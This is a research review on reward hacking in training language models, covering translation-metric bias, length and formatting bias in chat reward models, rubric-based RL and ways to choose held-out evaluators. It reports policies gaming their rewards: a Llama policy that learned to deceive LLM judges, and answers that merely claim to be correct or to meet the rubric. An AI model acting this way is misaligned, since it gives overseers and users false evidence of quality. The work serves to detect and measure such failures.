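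Higher is better in every column. Tuning with either judge greatly raised that judge's own score, slightly raised the other judge's score, and lowered both translation metrics, COMET and chrF. A developer who tuned with one judge and checked with the other would therefore have seen a small gain that seemed to confirm the improvement, while both metrics fell. Pombal and colleagues had no human grades for these translations, so the experiment cannot show whether the judges or the metrics were right.

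### A third of the sentences

Pombal and colleagues also looked at individual sentences, since averages can hide how a disagreement arises. As a control, they compared Tower-v2's 7-billion-parameter model with its 70-billion-parameter version, using greedy decoding for both. COMET and chrF scores changed in the same direction for more than 70% of sentences. When they compared greedy decoding with COMET-guided decoding on the smaller model, the scores changed in the same direction for about 63% of sentences, but for about 33%, COMET scores rose while chrF scores fell.

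Disagreement therefore rose only modestly. Its direction is the clearer sign of bias, because at most about 4% of sentences can have disagreed in the opposite direction. A developer who read a few translations and found that the metrics mostly agreed could easily miss the bias. Even for sentences whose chrF score did not change, COMET scores rose by almost 2 points on average. Choosing translations with BLEURT distorted COMET's scores in the same direction, though less strongly.

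The researchers then tested whether COMET also diverged from human judgments, using results from the 2024 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), where human graders score competing systems. They compared GPT-4, which the graders rated best for English to Chinese, with a large Tower-v2 system that used COMET for decoding. COMET overrated the Tower system relative to the human scores, as it had relative to chrF. This comparison is less controlled than the one with greedy output because the two systems differ in many ways besides decoding.

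The Tower system, an entry from the researchers' own group, ranked first in all 11 language pairs when the organizers used the automatic metrics MetricX and CometKiwi, but not when people judged it. Its translations had been chosen with a different metric, and combining MetricX and CometKiwi didn't correct the ranking.

Pombal and colleagues also checked how well each metric reproduced the human rankings of this system against its competitors, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. COMET scored 0.83, while MetricX and XCOMET-XL scored 0.82. Against the three strongest competitors, COMET scored 0.68 and the other two scored 0.65. Replacing the metric used for tuning with another neural metric therefore gained nothing. (The researchers propose a score correction for this situation, called MINTADJUST.)

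### When metrics only choose the training data

Indirect interference, where a metric is used to select training data, looked milder. Pombal and colleagues trained small models on 80,000 translation pairs from a pool of 10 million, either picked at random or ranked highest by one of three quality estimation metrics. Each metric still tended to give higher scores to the model trained on its own selection, but most metrics, including the lexical ones, scored models trained on filtered data above those trained on random data.

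From English into Chinese, for example, CometKiwi scored the model trained on random data 67.8, the one trained on MetricX's selection 72.1, and the one trained on its own selection 73.0. Training on MetricX's selection therefore produced most of the gain in CometKiwi score, though training on XCOMET's selection raised it only to 68.5. The MetricX and CometKiwi selections had almost no pairs in common, which makes it less likely that those two models improved only by copying quirks of the same examples. Training on CometKiwi's selection improved scores on all nine metrics in all four language directions. A developer could reasonably conclude that filtering helped, but not which metric was the best filter, since the metrics would mostly give the highest scores to models trained on their own selections.

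In one exception, from English into German, the model trained on XCOMET's selection scored higher than the random baseline on XCOMET (63.0 compared with 61.2) but lower on COMET (65.5 compared with 69.3) and chrF (39.6 compared with 50.8). A developer who used XCOMET both to filter and to evaluate would have mistaken a probable failure for a success. No human graders scored these models either, but agreement between lexical and neural metrics is more persuasive here because the two types disagreed so sharply under MBR.

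### Evidence on the other side

Pombal and colleagues cite four earlier studies in which people preferred the output of metric-guided decoding to that of greedy decoding or ordinary sampling. The null result from Kovacs and colleagues may reflect a stronger starting model, whose greedy translations left less room for improvement. The human preference for ensemble-guided translations shows that optimizing against metrics can improve quality, although a single metric is a poor measure of the gain and can overstate it.

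The drop in chrF is weak evidence of harm. A translation scores lower on chrF when it expresses the same meaning in different words from the reference, and sampled translations may use less predictable wording than greedy ones even if no metric picks among them. Kovacs and colleagues found that chrF tracked human ratings poorly. It also did worst in the comparison with the human rankings of the Tower system, scoring 0.60 overall and 0.46 against the three strongest competitors. Pombal and colleagues note that lexical metrics may even be biased against the translations that neural metrics choose. The case for shared bias in translation therefore depends on the human grades, and the drop in chrF is at most a warning sign.

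A further objection is that choosing among candidates is not the same as training a model's weights. MBR can output only translations that the model sampled, so with 128 candidates it can make any translation at most 128 times as likely. This limits drift from the sampling distribution to $\log 128$, or about 4.9, and with 20 candidates the limit is about 3.0. Training has no such built-in limit. Pombal and colleagues expect direct interference to be stronger than indirect interference, but the only indirect kind they tested was data filtering, in which the metric never scores the model's own output. In preference tuning the metric does score that output, so in this respect preference tuning is closer to MBR.

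Results from training are mixed. Pombal and colleagues cite earlier work in which models trained to maximize BLEURT produced absurd translations that BLEURT scored highly. However, a paper in the *Proceedings of the Tenth Conference on Machine Translation* (2025) reports improvements from Direct Quality Optimization, a variant of DPO that uses a quality estimation model in place of human preferences. Both automatic metrics and human evaluation showed the improvements.

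For the 2025 conference, the organizers had planned an automatic ranking based on a panel of language-model judges, which the WMT task page said was "to minimize the metric bias". The ranking they used combined two such judges with three neural metrics. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) warned in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* that this ranking might still favour systems that use MBR or quality estimation to choose among candidates.

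Shy-hunyuan-MT, the system that benefited most clearly, did not list either technique. It is a 7-billion-parameter model trained with preference tuning, and it came first in the automatic ranking for all but one language pair. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that human graders placed it considerably lower than the top systems. Preference tuning against related metrics would explain the difference, but other parts of its training might too. The graders still ranked it best among the entries restricted to small, openly licensed models.

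### From translation to chat models

The main lesson for chat models is that even a second scorer from another developer can confirm a gain that people don't see. Chat reward models and judges have the same kind of training overlap as translation metrics, and the experiment with Prometheus 2 and InstructScore suggests that language-model judges can have the same problem.

The size of the inflation does not carry over to chat models. A translation has to convey what the source says, which leaves little room for extra paragraphs, flattery or invented advice. A chat answer has room for all three, so a shared bias may inflate its score more. But chat models also start further from their final behaviour than a good translation system does from its best output, so more of their measured gain may be real. Translation experiments can't determine which effect is larger.

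Human grading is also a stronger check in translation than in chat. An annotator who marks errors can compare each phrase with the source and find a wrong number even in a fluent sentence. Most chat raters only choose the answer they prefer, so they may share the reward model's biases. A chat evaluation that copied the translation test would need graders who check individual claims against evidence, at least where such evidence exists.

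## Evidence from chat models

Chat experiments rarely have professional grades like those that revealed biases in the translation metrics. Most train a policy against one scorer, evaluate it with another language model, and treat disagreement as a sign of bias. A bias that both scorers share goes unnoticed unless someone reads the answers or tries another evaluator.

### Length, bold text and lists

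Early work focused on features that a program can count. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO on three sets of preference data: WebGPT, where people compared long answers; Stack, where upvotes ranked technical answers; and RLCD, where the labels were synthetic. Answers grew longer in all three settings. On WebGPT, the average rose from 100 to 230 tokens (words or parts of words).

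The researchers grouped answers of similar length and compared rewards before and after training within each group to find out how much of the rise in reward came from length. On WebGPT, higher scores at the same length accounted for only 2% of the rise. The share was 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack, where the starting model's answers were already close to the length limit.

They then trained policies without a reward model. The reward was $1 - |\mathrm{len}(y)/L - 1|$, which is highest when the answer $y$ is exactly $L$ tokens long. A set of prompted OpenAI models judged the trained policies' answers against the starting model's answers on 500 prompts per dataset.

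| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the learned reward model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| PPO with the length formula | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| No training, longest of 8 answers | 48% | 57% | 52% |

With 500 prompts, the sampling error is about 2 points, so the judge's results showed no clear difference between a reward model and a length target.

The bottom row is evidence that the judge did not simply count words. On WebGPT, the longest of eight answers averaged 141 tokens and won 48% of the time, while the policy trained for length averaged 118 tokens and won 56%. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty steered that policy toward more descriptive answers and away from padding. Without the penalty, its win rate was 53% on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD. The experiment is strong evidence that, apart from length, the policies learned little from these reward models that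 the judge could detect. It doesn't show how much of either gain was real, because the judge may favour length too, as the researchers warn.

In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) traced a format bias from the preference data into the policy. They removed every answer with bold text or lists from a set of preference pairs, then added a few pairs whose answers differed only in formatting, with the formatted answer labeled as better. Adding 0.7% of such pairs, at most about 500, raised the rate at which the reward model chose the bold version from 57.5% to 88%. For lists, the same share raised the rate from 51% to 77.5%. GPT-4 Turbo, a common judge at the time, chose the bold version 89.5% of the time and the list 76% of the time, so a few hundred pairs were enough to give the reward model nearly the same format preferences as the judge.

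The researchers then trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters against a reward model biased toward both formats. They compared one round of DPO, three rounds of DPO with new answers from the current policy in each round, and PPO.

| Model | Answers with bold | Answers with lists | AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate | GSM8K | MATH | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.4% | 27.0% | 10.2% | 76.9 | 30.0 | 63.4 |
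| DPO, one round | 4.2% | 44.8% | 21.4% | 79.4 | 31.4 | 63.4 |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% | 28.8% | 73.6 | 30.6 | 64.0 |
| DPO, three rounds | 26.9% | 55.6% | 33.1% | 80.5 | 30.7 | 62.8 |

The win rates are corrected for length but not for bold text or lists, and they rise with the amount of formatting. The last three columns show scores on two mathematics tests and one programming test, all with checkable answers. These scores changed much less and did not always rise. A shared bias would produce this pattern, but the pattern doesn't prove one. Preference training mainly aims at better conversation, which mathematics tests don't measure, and Zhang and colleagues don't report scores on the same benchmarks for a policy trained with a clean reward model. Without that comparison, nobody can tell how many of the 23 points between the top and bottom rows came from formatting.

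### Training against a judge's student

More recent experiments use language-model judges to supply the reward. The most revealing, by Liu and colleagues, followed the gold-model design of Gao and colleagues. The gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, which scored answers from 0 to 9. The training judges were smaller models (Qwen3, 1.7 to 14 billion parameters) trained to reproduce those scores on about 164,000 examples.

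Some of the training judges output a score directly, while the *reasoning judges* write out their thinking first. The reasoning judges learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning (*distillation*), then trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded accurate scores. The policies were Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B, all already tuned as assistants. Each trained for up to 1,200 steps, and the gold judge then scored its answers to 1,000 new prompts.

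With non-reasoning judges, the results resembled those of Gao and colleagues. Most policies eventually received the maximum score of 9 from the judge that trained them, while their gold scores peaked and then fell. Larger training judges raised the peak and delayed the fall, but even the 14-billion-parameter judge didn't prevent it. A KL penalty didn't help either, at any of the four strengths the researchers tried. The gold judge worked as an evaluator should in these runs, since its scores fell as the policies learned to exploit the training judge.

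The policies trained with distilled reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters scored high with both the training judge and the gold judge. Their gold scores rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then climbed steeply. Liu and colleagues read more than 100 answers from the Llama policy and found that it had learned to deceive the judge instead of helping the user. A developer who saw only the scores would probably have declared the training a success. The researchers rewrote the gold judge's instructions several times to warn against such answers, but the judge still gave the answers high scores.

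The Llama policy's answers also misled GPT-4.1, which was not used in the training. GPT-4.1 is the judge for Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark that compares a model's answers with a fixed baseline model's. The policy scored 89.6% on the 250 creative-writing prompts, slightly above DeepSeek-R1 (89.2%) and Gemini 2.5 (85.2%), but only 39.1% on 500 difficult prompts, many about software or mathematics. A second Llama policy, trained with a judge that compared answers in pairs, scored 90.8% on the creative-writing prompts and 86.2% on the difficult ones, about level with OpenAI's o3 on both sets.

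Those figures already include a statistical correction for style. Without it, the second policy scored 99.2% and 97.2%, so the correction removed 8 to 11 points and left nearly all of the inflation. The two Qwen policies scored lower on the benchmark, which the researchers attribute to differences between the starting models.

### What the distillation changed

Liu and colleagues varied the training judge to find out why some policies scored well with the gold judge and others didn't. The agreement figures below come from a fixed set of 738 answers and use a scale where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

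| Training judge | Agreement with the gold judge | Policies' gold scores |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | collapsed |
| 14B, no reasoning, with the gold judge's grading criteria | 89.7 | collapsed |
| 4B, reasoning, no distillation | 85.1 | collapsed |
| 8B, reasoning, no distillation | 86.0 | collapsed |
| 4B, reasoning, distilled | 85.9 | high |
| 8B, reasoning, distilled | 89.3 | high |

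Agreement with the gold judge on a fixed audit set did not predict the outcome. The non-reasoning judge with grading criteria had the highest agreement in the table, yet its policies collapsed. The two 4-billion-parameter judges differed in agreement by less than a point but produced opposite results.

The researchers conclude that access to the gold judge's reasoning is essential for training an effective judge. A less welcome explanation for this result is that the two judges share biases. A judge trained on the gold judge's written reasoning, rather than only its scores, may learn how the gold judge reaches its verdicts, including the steps at which it can be misled. A weakness that a policy finds in the trained judge is then probably present in the gold judge too. This resembles preference leakage, except that the student model here is the judge rather than the policy.

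The experiment wasn't designed to test this explanation, and some of its results show that distilling a judge from the gold judge is not enough to make them share a weakness. Gold scores still fell with a distilled judge of 1.7 billion parameters, though less severely than with its non-reasoning counterpart. An 8-billion-parameter judge that learned from much shorter reasoning, about 43 tokens per answer instead of 982, also led to reward hacking. A distilled judge apparently has to copy the gold judge in some detail before it shares a weakness this specific.

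Liu and colleagues' two evaluators, gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1, also both come from OpenAI. Arena-Hard allows Gemini 2.5 as the judge too, but the researchers chose GPT-4.1 because its clearer versioning makes results easier to reproduce. No judge from another developer scored the policies, so the experiment can't distinguish a weakness of OpenAI's models from one that most judges have. The Qwen training judges had the weakness too, but they had learned from gpt-oss-120b.

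### Rescoring with three developers' judges

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) did use judges from several developers in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They studied training with *rubrics*, lists of weighted criteria written for each prompt. A criterion for a medical question might be that the answer mentions a certain side effect. A judge decides which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met.

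The main policy was Qwen2.5-7B, trained separately on medical and science questions. One run in each field used GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, and the other used gpt-oss-120b. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then applied the same rubrics to the same answers. On the starting model's answers, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, while gpt-oss-120b agreed on 92% in both fields.

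The researchers wanted to know what the policy was learning at each stage, so they looked only at criteria that the training judge had begun to credit since the previous checkpoint, 25 steps earlier. The *exploitation rate* is the weighted share of these new credits that the whole panel rejects:

$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum w\,N\,J}{\sum w\,N}$$

The sums run over all criteria for all test prompts. Here $w$ is the criterion's weight, $N$ is 1 if the training judge newly credits the criterion, and $J$ is 1 if all three panel members judge that the answer doesn't meet it.

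| Training judge | Field | Exploitation rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | medicine | rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | science | rose from 63% to 75% |
| gpt-oss-120b | medicine | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| gpt-oss-120b | science | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

Under GPT-4o-mini, the training reward kept rising while the panel's score improved much less and levelled off. By the end, the panel judged that most of what the policy newly got credit for was missing from its answers. Under gpt-oss-120b, the two scores stayed close. Repeating the medical run with GPT-4o-mini on policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters gave almost the same increase in the exploitation rate, so the effect wasn't limited to a small policy.

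The decline also appeared on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark. The policy trained with GPT-4o-mini as judge peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained with gpt-oss-120b reached 0.319 and stayed near that score. The HealthBench grader was GPT-4.1, from the same developer as both training judges. It caught errors that GPT-4o-mini had missed, although it rewarded deceptive answers in the experiment by Liu and colleagues. A shared developer is therefore a reason for suspicion, but doesn't by itself make an evaluator useless.

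The panel isn't a perfect reference either. Each of its three judges agreed with the majority of the other two on 95% to 97% of criteria. On a separate set of answers marked by medical and science experts, they scored only 79 to 81 on macro-F1, a measure of accuracy that weights passes and fails equally and has a maximum of 100. The measures and the answers differ, but the contrast suggests that the judges share some errors. gpt-oss-120b scored 80 on the same expert labels, about the same as the judges, so some of the credits the panel rejected in its runs may have been correct. GPT-4o-mini scored 75 to 76, so panel errors are a less likely explanation for its much higher exploitation rates.

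Both training judges made the same kinds of mistakes in nearly the same proportions, though GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many as the other. They marked a criterion with several parts as met when the answer satisfied only some of them, gave credit for claims the answer only implied, or accepted something on the same topic in place of the exact point. Mahmoud and colleagues take this as a sign of fundamental limits in checking answers against rubrics. The evidence for that is thin, because it comes from only two judges, both from the same developer.

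### A bias in the rubric

The panel and the training judges also used the same rubrics. To test the rubrics' effect, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare the final medical policy trained with gpt-oss-120b against its starting model, once with the rubrics and once without. With the rubrics, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without them, the same three models preferred the starting model on 78.4%.

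Without the rubrics, the judges rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several dimensions. The trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness, but it lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness. Its answers had become 2.8 times as long. The rubrics probably encouraged this, since about 90% of their weight was on things that an answer should include and less than 9% on errors or unwanted content. Training raised the share of inclusion criteria met from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share met for errors and unwanted content fell from 51.6% to 49.6%.

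A developer could therefore use judges from three companies, find that they all confirm the gain, and still be wrong, because all three apply a rubric that favours long and inclusive answers. The earlier lineage checklist omits the grading instructions and should include them.

The result without rubrics may exaggerate in the other direction. In that comparison, the judges were told to count false claims, to prefer a short, accurate answer to a longer one with several mistakes, and to score conciseness as one of the dimensions. These instructions are reasonable for medical answers, but they disfavor the kind of answer that the rubrics had encouraged. The expert labels tested only how well the panel applies rubrics, so its overall preferences, and therefore the 78.4%, were not checked against human judgment. The two percentages show how strongly the instructions influence the verdict, and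 the true gain could lie anywhere between them.

The same researchers tested a warning signal that doesn't require a judge. The policy writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and the signal is how much less probable those answers become under the policy when the rubric is removed. This drop shrinks as training teaches the policy to meet the criteria unprompted. The signal tracked the panel's rubric score closely, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97. Under GPT-4o-mini, both stopped improving in mid-training. A developer could have used the signal to decide when to stop training, but because it takes the rubric as its target, it would miss a fault in the rubric.

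### Biases that researchers injected

In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) chose the training judge's bias themselves, whereas researchers in all the experiments above had to infer it from the judge's behaviour. One judge scored answers against a rubric, and another checked for a single feature, such as self-praise. The reward was the rubric score plus a bonus of 0.5 if the feature was present. They trained Qwen3-4B on this reward with four different features, on instruction-following prompts and on health questions.

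In six of the eight runs, the policy learned to collect the bonus while its rubric score stalled or fell. The table compares those runs with training on the rubric score alone. "Own test" is a benchmark for the skill being trained.

| Reward | Instructions: own test | Instructions: Arena-Hard | Health: own test | Health: Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 31.7 | 10.3 | 42.8 | 10.3 |
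| Rubric only | 33.3 | 8.5 | 47.4 | 10.6 |
| Bonus for specific words | 27.3 | 9.5 | 44.4 | 10.5 |
| Bonus for self-praise | 23.7 | 10.5 | 36.1 | 8.5 |
| Bonus for a fixed format | 27.3 | 7.0 | no hacking | no hacking |
| Bonus for blessing phrases | no hacking | no hacking | 43.2 | 10.7 |

Self-praise did the most damage on both in-domain tests. It lowered the instruction-following score by 9.6 points compared with training on the rubric alone, yet that policy scored 2 points higher on Arena-Hard. Wang and colleagues suggest that the Arena-Hard judge rewards some of the same features. They don't test this, and the health policy trained with self-praise is evidence against it, since its Arena-Hard score fell. The Arena-Hard scores are all low and close together, so some of the differences may be noise. On WritingBench, another general benchmark, every policy with an injected bias scored lower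 than the starting model. The safer conclusion is that a general benchmark can easily miss damage to a particular skill.

Policies also learn self-praise without an artificial bonus. *OPD Before RL*, a 2026 paper on rubric training, reports that judges can give high scores to answers that merely claim to be correct or to satisfy the rubric. To check for this, the paper describes searching for such claims by keyword, then having a judge regrade those answers with instructions not to reward the claim alone. After 600 steps in one of its runs, all eight answers received full rubric credit on 41.2% of prompts. On those prompts, the rubric score can't distinguish better answers from worse ones, so any further change has to come from other parts of the reward.

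The timing of reward hacking in Wang and colleagues' runs fits the linear-Gaussian model. The policies exploited a feature sooner if it tended to occur in good answers early in training. When the odds of the feature appearing were about equal in good and bad answers, hacking began by step 68 on health questions and step 116 on instruction following. When the odds were about half as high in good answers as in bad ones, hacking began only after 460 to 478 steps. The two runs without hacking involved features that were probably rare in their settings, as Shapira and colleagues' result would predict. Six runs are few for a general rule, but developers should probably worry most about features that often accompany good answers, such as lists and extra detail.

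### Gains that held up

Some of these gains were real. Training on an uncorrupted rubric score raised the HealthBench score of Wang and colleagues' policy by 4.6 points. The gain fell to 1.6 points with the bonus for specific words and to 0.4 with the bonus for blessing phrases. Only the bonus for self-praise left the policy with a lower HealthBench score than before training.

Even the policy that exploited GPT-4o-mini kept most of its HealthBench gain. When gpt-oss-120b was the training judge, the whole panel rejected only a minority of the new credits. If the rubric describes what users need, most of that improvement is probably real.

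That condition matters because HealthBench is also a set of rubrics. Its physician-written rubrics give more weight to errors and unwanted content than the training rubrics do (22.5% compared with 8.6%), but about three quarters of their weight still goes to things an answer should include. Mahmoud and colleagues found the same reversal on HealthBench prompts, where judges without a rubric again preferred the starting model. So although HealthBench is independent of the training judge, it shares the training rubric's emphasis on what an answer should include.

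Ouyang and colleagues' check with a second group of human raters remains the strongest evidence of a real gain. The later experiments mainly use language models and automatic tests to compare answers before and after training. They are better at showing that a gain is inflated than at showing how a fair reader would have judged it.

### How hard the policy trains and who checks it

Inflation was usually smaller early in training. In the medical run with GPT-4o-mini, the HealthBench score rose before it fell, and in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, one round of DPO added far less bold text than three. A moderate gain from a short run is therefore more trustworthy than a large gain from a long one. However, the reward model's biases can matter from the first step if the starting model already often produces the favoured features.

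A developer can't rely on a falling score as a warning, because a policy that exploits a weakness shared by the reward model and the evaluator gets a higher score from the evaluator. The score of the Llama policy that deceived gpt-oss-120b rose most steeply late in training.

The evidence is less clear than the lineage checklist might suggest about how closely the evaluator must be related to the training judge for this to happen. A training judge came to share gpt-oss-120b's weakness when it learned from that model's detailed reasoning, but not when it learned only from its scores. GPT-4.1 was deceived even though it had no direct part in that training, but it detected the decline under GPT-4o-mini. With a common rubric, even judges from three developers approved answers that they rejected without it.

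The accuracy of the training judge also matters. Two experiments used gpt-oss-120b as a judge. When Mahmoud and colleagues used it as the training judge, the policy exploited it only moderately. When Liu and colleagues used it as the gold judge, it gave high scores to deceptive answers. One possible reason for the difference is that checking specific criteria, as in the rubric runs by Mahmoud and colleagues, leaves less room for deception than giving one overall score. Training length may also explain it, since the rubric runs ended by step 475, while the gold scores in the experiment by Liu and colleagues began to rise steeply only after 700 steps. However, the two groups used different batch sizes, so their step counts aren't directly comparable, and neither group tested these explanations.

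Rescoring Liu and colleagues' policies with Gemini or Claude would partly answer the question. If those judges rejected the deceptive answers, one evaluator from another developer would have been enough to catch the problem. If they also scored the answers highly, switching language-model judges would not have helped, and catching the problem would have required a human reader or a check against the user's actual request.

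## Choosing a held-out evaluator

A *held-out evaluator* is one that the developer did not use in training and chose because it seems unlikely to share the reward model's biases. The options range from a second judge, which costs almost nothing, to checks against known outcomes, which aren't possible for many tasks. Evaluators that are more independent of the reward model generally cost more.

### A second judge

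The easiest check is to rescore the same answers with another model from the judge's developer. This helps rule out errors specific to one model version, but the two models may still have learned from the same preference data or teacher. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found an average correlation of about 0.4 between the errors of three Gemini judges on RewardBench, a set of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better. The scores alone don't reveal when this check fails, because both judges' scores rise together. This happened in the experiment by Liu and colleagues, where GPT-4.1 accepted the kind of deceptive answers that had fooled gpt-oss-120b.

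Using a judge of different lineage requires little extra beyond filling in the lineage checklist, and it should remove preferences that come from one developer's data. Among the strongest models, though, the benefit may be small. In the same study, leading judges from different developers had an average error correlation of 0.42, about the same as the Gemini judges had with each other. Adjusting for pair difficulty made almost no difference.

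Small open-weight judges were far more independent of the leading ones, with a correlation of 0.07, but they chose the better answer in 66% of pairs, compared with 89% for the leading judges. A weak judge's noisy verdicts pull every win rate toward 50%, so a lower win rate from such a judge is not in itself evidence that the old judge's win rate was inflated. A developer can check for this by testing both judges on pairs whose better answer is known. If the new judge is as accurate as the old one on those pairs and still measures a smaller gain, noise is an unlikely explanation.

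### Panels of judges

A panel combines the verdicts of several judges by averaging or voting. Suppose three judges replace the one in the earlier example, again with invented weights. All three give sycophancy a weight of 0.3, but their weights on length are 0.4, 0 and −0.4. They measure gains of 1.29, 1.09 and 0.89, which average 1.09, while the true gain is 1.00. The errors on length cancel because they differ from judge to judge. The 0.09 from sycophancy remains because every judge makes the same error, and adding more judges that share it would not reduce it.

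Real panels also have fewer private errors to cancel than their size suggests. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* estimates how many independent judges a panel is worth:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,\bar\phi}$$

Here $k$ is the number of judges and $\bar\phi$ is the average correlation between their errors. Nine judges from seven model families had an average correlation of 0.39 when they decided whether one sentence follows from another, so they were equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise this figure above 2.6.

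The majority vote of the nine-judge panel matched the majority of 100 human annotators on 72.0% of items, compared with 71.8% for its best single judge. In a simulation where the judges had the same individual error rates but voted independently, the majority was right about 94% of the time. More sophisticated ways of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of gaps like this, even when the method had access to the correct answers. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges would almost never all be wrong together.

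Panels of stronger judges can be less independent. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right on 91% to 93% of the RewardBench pairs in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, but their errors correlated at 0.56, which made the three equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. Adding five small open-weight judges to six leading ones raised the effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. The mixed panel was slightly less accurate than the three strong judges on RewardBench (91.5% compared with 93.3%) but more accurate on a set of safety questions.

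Correlated votes also make a result look more certain than it is. The researchers drew repeated samples of 100 pairs and tested whether ten judges significantly preferred one side. In 28% of samples, the difference was significant when each vote counted as a separate observation, but not when each pair did. A report should therefore calculate sampling error from the number of prompts, however many judges vote on each.

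Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, compared ratings from a panel of LLM judges with human ratings. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rated 2,500 answers from 25 language models, and no judge rated a model from its own developer. A group of 151 online raters rated 300 of the same answers. One of the five traits was verbosity, which the study associates with disclaimers, preambles and unrequested offers. Across the 25 models, verbosity ratings correlated with word count at 0.87 for the LLM judges and 0.44 for the human raters.

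The gap is probably smaller than it looks because the human verbosity ratings had a reliability of only 0.31, which limits their correlation with any other measure to about $\sqrt{0.31} = 0.56$. Correcting for this raises the 0.44 correlation to about 0.79. The raters also scored verbosity rather than quality, so the result doesn't show that the judges reward length. It does suggest that verbosity scores from all three developers' judges depend heavily on word count, even though verbosity is supposed to involve more than length.

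The study also found that language models' descriptions of their own responsiveness, roughly how well they adapt to and engage with the user, correlated at 0.53 with the judges' ratings but only 0.18 with the human ratings. Controlling for length and formatting did not remove the correlation with the judges' ratings. The evidence is thin, since the difference was barely significant in a single test on 25 models. But if the judges and the models they rate do share some idea of a good assistant, comparing the judges with each other would not reveal it. Contreras points out more generally that the standard safeguards of using several judges, checking their agreement and reversing the order of answers address differences among judges but not the biases they share.

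### Scoring every policy with every scorer

A developer with several policies and several scorers can fill in a grid, with a row for each policy and a column for each reward model or judge. The gain in each cell has three parts:

$$g_{ij} = a_i + b_j + c_{ij}$$

The term $a_i$ is how well policy $i$ scores across all scorers, $b_j$ is how high scorer $j$'s scores are across all policies, and $c_{ij}$ is the remainder. A large $c_{ij}$ where scorer $j$ was used to train policy $i$ suggests that the policy learned preferences peculiar to that scorer. The translation experiments on metric interference produced grids of this kind, in which the highest COMET scores went to translations selected using COMET, and likewise for BLEURT.

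The grid can't detect a bias that all its scorers share, because such a bias raises $a_i$ just as real quality does. To detect one, the grid needs at least one column from outside the group. In *CHARM*, Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2025) used Chatbot Arena ratings, which come from human votes, as the outside column. They ran five reward models on many policies' answers to 805 prompts and compared the average scores with the Arena ratings. The scores and ratings were strongly correlated overall, but some policies scored far higher than their ratings warranted. One was a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model tuned on preferences, which sometimes outscored much stronger models.

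The overvalued policies had all gone through preference optimization, often with labels from language models. AlpacaEval, which uses a language-model judge, showed a similar pattern. A developer who compared only the reward models and the judge could have taken their agreement as confirmation.

Zhu and colleagues measure the discrepancy for a pair of policies as

$$\text{mismatch} = \left|\frac{\hat P - P}{\max(P,\, 1-P)}\right|$$

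where $\hat P$ is the first policy's win rate according to the reward model and $P$ is the win rate implied by the Arena ratings. If the ratings imply 40% and the reward model gives 85%, the mismatch is 0.45/0.60, or 0.75. For the Gemma model against GPT-4o-mini, it ranged from 0.16 to 0.64 across the five reward models. Arena voters have biases of their own and vote on different prompts, so the mismatch is a warning and not a direct measure of error.

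Filling in the grid takes little compute once the policies exist. Six policies, five scorers and 500 prompts require 15,000 scores. Training extra policies just to add rows takes much more compute.

### Learning a score correction

Pombal and colleagues tried to correct the inflated score itself. Their method, MINTADJUST, starts from the idea that metrics have a stable relationship on ordinary translations, which tuning on one of them disturbs. It has four steps:

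1. Choose translations from a system that no metric has influenced, and score each one with the affected metric (COMET in their experiment) and several others.
2. Fit a regression that predicts a translation's COMET score from its other scores. The researchers used a *random forest*, which averages the predictions of many small decision trees, here 1,000.
3. Score the competing systems' translations, including those of the system tuned on COMET, with the other metrics only.
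4. Feed these scores into the regression, and use the predicted COMET score in place of the real one.

Suppose the tuned system's translation has a COMET score of 90, but untuned translations with the same scores on the other metrics usually get 87. MINTADJUST records 87 instead of 90. Fitting MINTADJUST requires no human grades.

The researchers tested the correction on the 2024 WMT shared task, where a large Tower-v2 system had used COMET to choose its translations. They compared that system with its competitors in 11 language pairs. They scored each metric by *soft pairwise accuracy*, which is 1 if the metric ranks the systems as human graders do, with the same statistical confidence.

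| Evaluator | All competitors | Three strongest competitors |
|---|---|---|
| COMET, uncorrected | 0.8277 | 0.6775 |
| COMET with MINTADJUST | 0.8278 | 0.6846 |
| MetricX | 0.8219 | 0.6522 |
| XCOMET-XL | 0.8199 | 0.6476 |

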